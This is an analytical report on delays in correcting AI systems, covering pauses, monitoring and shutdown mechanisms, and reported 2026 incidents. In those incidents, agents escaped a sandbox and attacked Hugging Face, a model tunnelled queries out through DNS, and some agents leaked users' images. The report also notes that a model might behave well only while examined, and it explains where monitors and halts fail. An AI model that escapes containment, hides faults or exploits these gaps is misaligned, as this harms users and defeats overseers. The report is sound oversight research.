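Errors that grow by themselves become more plausible if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a quantitative model of this situation and knows of no earlier one. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into a cooperative part and an uncooperative part, which tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and correct. In the model, about 6 per cent of cooperative work accidentally contributes to the uncooperative part. Apart from this, the two parts reproduce themselves equally effectively.

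The delay in the model comes from the time it takes to fix known faults. From five of Anthropic's reports on its own models, EleutherAI estimates that a known kind of misbehaviour takes about four months to fall by half. Meanwhile, AI labour doubles about every five months. Overseers can at first detect half of all misbehaviour, but because repairs take time, they have fixed only about 28 per cent of it.

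In the central projection, the uncooperative share rises from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Either fixing known faults about six times faster or monitoring about three times as much would keep the share below 10 per cent. But even extremely fast repairs would leave it at about 8 per cent, because overseers cannot fix faults they have not detected. These results depend on uncertain assumptions. If only a tenth of misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself, the share settles at around 1.5 per cent.

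EleutherAI's model supports the claim that slow correction can fail to keep up with a growing problem, but it does not test whether strong, late corrections make the problem worse. Every correction in the model affects only uncooperative work, so overseers cannot damage cooperative work by mistake, which EleutherAI lists as a limitation. The uncooperative share changes smoothly in the model's projections, but this is poor evidence that real overseers would not cause swings, because the model leaves out harmful corrections.

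The process under oversight also has delays. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI research in which a new idea speeds up further research only after developers have trained and deployed a system that uses it. Any fixed delay of this kind prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the growth rate still keeps rising if the returns to research are high enough. If an error grew in step with such a process, a would keep rising too, and any fixed delay in oversight would eventually be too long.

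*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to the oscillation seen in aircraft. It simulates groups of 240 software agents under an institution that punishes them after a delay. Agents that react only to the current level of alarm escalate as soon as it drops. The punishment arrives too late to stop them, and the alarm rises again, starting another cycle. Agents that learn from past punishment are more stable, and agents with fixed behaviour are immune. The paper concludes that institutions should reduce delay before they restrict the agents' ability to adapt.

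Memory helps in these results, as it did in the earlier comparison between a simple control rule and a simulated pilot that remembers its recent commands. But the overseer in the simulation is a computer program, and the agents are much simpler than current AI systems. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured oscillation in a real AI system under human correction, although relevant work may use a different term for it.

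*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a mathematical result that counts against this case. It analyses a controller that updates its setting from observed losses and keeps the average loss close to a target. If feedback arrives up to D rounds late, the bound on the average loss after t rounds rises only by an amount proportional to D/(t + 1). With a delay of ten rounds, the increase is on the order of 1 per cent after 1,000 rounds and keeps shrinking.

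This guarantee is useful when errors are small, frequent and reversible. It does not limit the damage from one large swing, because the average can stay near its target even when individual losses are severe. If each minute of trading counted as sound or faulty, Knight's 45 faulty minutes would have made up less than 0.05 per cent of a year's trading.

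## The case that the comparison fails or that pausing solves the problem

Control theory can also give reason for optimism about overseeing AI. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that feedback makes it easier to keep an AI system close to what people want. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors.

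Millidge compares much of the earlier thinking about recursive self-improvement to a space agency that has never heard of steering. The agency would try to reach Mars by aiming the rocket perfectly at launch, and its physicists would correctly calculate that slight turbulence makes this hopeless. Real spacecraft reach Mars by measuring their deviation and correcting it on the way. By the same reasoning, the first self-improving system might not need perfect values if its values start out roughly right and developers correct them often. Millidge adds that a controller can be much simpler than the thing it controls, as a thermostat is, so relatively weak systems might keep a much stronger one on course.

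Millidge grants that a long delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable, but replies that a physical process runs at its own speed, whereas developers can pause an AI system after each round of self-improvement for as long as they need to check it. Even if they could not, Millidge expects each round to take weeks or months if it involves retraining, which is slow enough for people to take part.

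Most of the critical comments on the post were about measurement rather than delay. One reader objected that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can plot the course that the corrections should maintain. Another argued that a controller is only as good as its measurements. If developers could reliably measure how far a model was from what people want, they could train it directly on that measure and would hardly need control theory. If the measure were imperfect, they would run into Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Other readers warned that AI systems may change in jumps, which makes trends misleading. They also warned that the first system may already have the wrong aims and stay controllable only because it is weak. In that case, the extra time a pause gives people to examine the system might not help, because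 the system might behave well whenever they examined it.

These replies weaken Millidge's case that feedback will keep AI systems on course, but they mostly do not answer the point about delay. A pause gives people time to respond to a fault but does not reveal the fault.

### What a pause does to the delay

Unlike an aircraft a few feet above a runway, a training run can stop while people decide on a correction, and the model doesn't change in the meantime. In the step-by-step rule at the start of this report, a two-step delay lowered the highest stable gain from 2 to 0.618. If the process pauses until each correction takes effect, the delay disappears and the limit returns to 2.

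The effect is greater for an error that grows by itself. Suppose developers run a system for T days while its error grows at a rate a. They then stop it, remove a fraction k of the error, and restart it. From one check to the next, the error changes as follows:

x(next) = (1 − k)·e^(aT)·x

The error shrinks if

1 − e^(−aT) < k < 1 + e^(−aT)

This condition does not depend on how long the check takes. In the earlier example, with a growth rate of 0.1 per day, no proportional correction could stabilise the system after a twelve-day delay. If the system is paused, a twelve-day check delays the work by twelve days but does not affect stability.

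| Days of running between checks | Growth of the error before each check | Share of the error that repairs must remove | Share of time spent running, if each check takes 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1-fold | 10 to 190 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 7 | 2-fold | 50 to 150 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 14 | 4-fold | 75 to 125 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 30 | 20-fold | 95 to 105 per cent | 71 per cent |

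(Removing more than 100 per cent means overshooting, so that an error in the opposite direction remains.)

With frequent checks, repairs can be very inaccurate, but little time is left for the work itself. A company in a hurry would prefer longer runs between checks, which need much more accurate repairs.

The calculation also assumes that people can see the whole error. If each check missed a random half of it, developers could remove at most half each time, so they would have to pause the system more than once every seven days, the time the error takes to double here. If every check missed the same half, no schedule of pauses would contain the error.

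### Earlier versions and approval at intervals

AI developers can often restore an earlier version of a system, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, whereas a pilot cannot put an aircraft back where it was ten seconds ago. Restoring an earlier version spares developers from having to judge how large a correction to make from old information, which pilots get wrong in an oscillation. Developers still need to know that the earlier version will work under present conditions. When Knight Capital's engineers tried to stop faulty trading by removing their newest code, they made it worse.

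An overseer who approves or rejects each new version does not steer continuously either. Rejection leaves the old version in place, so a slow decision delays a release but does not push the system in the wrong direction. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, can continue. The Shuttle simulator tests offer some support for correcting at intervals, since the engineer who made short, separate inputs coped better with delay.

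Requiring approval works less well when a system takes many steps between approvals, or when each step looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and to better align such models with people's intentions during long tasks.

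Over a longer period, a series of approvals can become a feedback loop. The back-and-forth changes to ChatGPT's tone suggest this, though delay was probably not their main cause.

### Letting go and switching off

A stable aircraft tends to settle after the pilot lets go of the controls, but a system that is still learning to exploit a flawed measure may not. If its overseers only stop correcting the measure, training continues to reward the exploitation and the problem can grow. They have to stop the training, and a pilot in flight has no equivalent option.

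By contrast, a released model generally does not change by itself, so a company that has made several hurried corrections to it can wait to see their effects, provided the remaining fault is tolerable.

The difference in timescale also favours the organisation. Unlike a pilot in a severe oscillation, a company with days to respond can study its records, notice that its last two corrections worked against each other, and allow for repairs that have not yet taken effect. It has nothing like the tensed arm or the stick forces that complicate some oscillations in flight. But stability depends on the delay relative to the speed of the process, so a three-day response is slow if the system changes a great deal in three days.

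Time to think also helps less when nobody knows what has changed. The F-35A pilot in Alaska held a conference call with engineers, yet the aircraft still switched to its ground settings in the air. Together, the differences weaken the prediction that overseers will produce oscillations, but they do less to address the worry that overseers will act too late.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the SEC, gives a central role to one investor's sale of futures worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program sold in proportion to the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When fast traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose and the program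 sold faster.

The contracts were E-Minis, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that their price fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to buy the rest.

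At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that the exchange designed this "stop logic" to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices stabilised. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave participants time to supply the missing orders.

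The timing supports this explanation, because the pause came exactly at the day's low. But stop logic acts only when prices are already falling very fast, and bargain hunters might have arrived without it, so a single event cannot settle the question. The market also remained fragile. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting to trade stayed much lower than before.

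The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares continued to fall. According to the staff report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their value moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which they could do because they controlled the records, but less extreme trades stood. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

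The Flash Crash was a runaway fall in prices, not an oscillation caused by late human corrections. It is fairly good evidence that briefly stopping a fast process can let slower participants catch up, but weaker evidence about pauses that people have to order themselves, because an automatic rule started this one.

### Thirty-five seconds at OpenAI

OpenAI's recent incidents involved human decisions as well as automatic ones. In July 2026, thousands of its AI agents escaped a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of the agents took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls.

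OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new procedure. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, a research model working on a search task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.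 Because the first human response was quick and most of the delay came afterwards, the incident is closer to a failed actuator in an aircraft than to a slow pilot.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models, and described its overall approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system, which halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the Control Room itself fails. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) attributes the 35 seconds to the temporary storage of permission checks, and says OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The halt no longer depends on whether a researcher's own program includes a stop function.

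If this system had worked in September, and the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a halt at once, the run would have ended in under 20 minutes instead of nearly three hours. That would be a large improvement, but the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to halt. Under the August procedure, up to an hour could pass before that decision, and after a full hour's wait the halt itself would account for about 1 per cent of the total delay.

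A large group of agents can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them together on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds (an assumed rate), they would take 35,000 actions during the halt and 3.6 million in the hour before it. OpenAI's system is now meant to stop the job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human decision from the loop, but it still relies on prompt detection and a working shutdown, and the shutdown in September did not work.

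### Fourteen days at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic in November. One proposal would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

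This is close to what Millidge recommends, because it inserts a check between one generation and the next. Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly people can find and repair faults. If a known kind of misbehaviour halves about every four months, as EleutherAI estimated, it would fall by about 8 per cent in 14 days, 30 per cent in 60 days and 40 per cent in 90 days. Staff might work faster if they spent the wait on repairs, and they could also decide not to use the model. But 14 days seems better suited to catching an obvious fault than to repairing one that is hard to fix.

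Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long such measures would delay the full automation of AI research. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would cause a median delay of about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would cause a delay of about two months.

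Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so most of the development process keeps running. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and they measure the time gained, not how well anyone uses it. They suggest that a pause must cover the activities that drive progress to give overseers much more time.

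### The stop requirement in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

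The last phrase matters because some systems are dangerous when they stop. An AI system that helps to run a power grid may need a controlled handover, just as an aircraft needs a landing. The article sets no time limit for the halt. The Act also generally exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so it would normally not cover a training run like the one OpenAI stopped in September.

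The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. So there is no record yet of how well it works.

### Where pausing falls short

A pause is easiest before release, when few people depend on the system. OpenAI's Control Room covers research workloads, not the products its customers use. Stopping a widely used product can cause harm, especially if a hospital or business has no substitute ready. Even withdrawing one version can be hard to sustain. OpenAI restored GPT-4o five days after replacing it. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot halt copies running on other people's computers.

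People also have to know that something is wrong. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began treating the July breach as a security incident on 5 July, the day after an internal service the agents were misusing broke down. Kahn says OpenAI discovered the agents attacking Hugging Face on 20 July. If both dates are right, staff responded to the first symptom about two weeks before they found the attack.

OpenAI did not find every weakness during the pause that followed. The September model escaped through a gap in the network restrictions that the August improvements had not closed, and OpenAI had to stop training again. The first repairs were incomplete, but they do not seem to have pushed the system in the wrong direction, so two pauses within three months need not be a sign of oscillation. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look where the gap was.

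Pausing is expensive for a company with close rivals. OpenAI reports that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic had argued days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market.

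Anthropic delayed a model in November, although no incident had forced it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercial pressure therefore makes pauses shorter and rarer but does not rule them out. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, resuming only if negotiations with China failed.

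Even a prompt pause comes after some of the damage, as it would have at Knight Capital. Some of OpenAI's agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet before the company disclosed the incidents. OpenAI dropped the model that reached the chatbot in September and planned a fresh training run, but a new model does not recover images that other people may already have copied.
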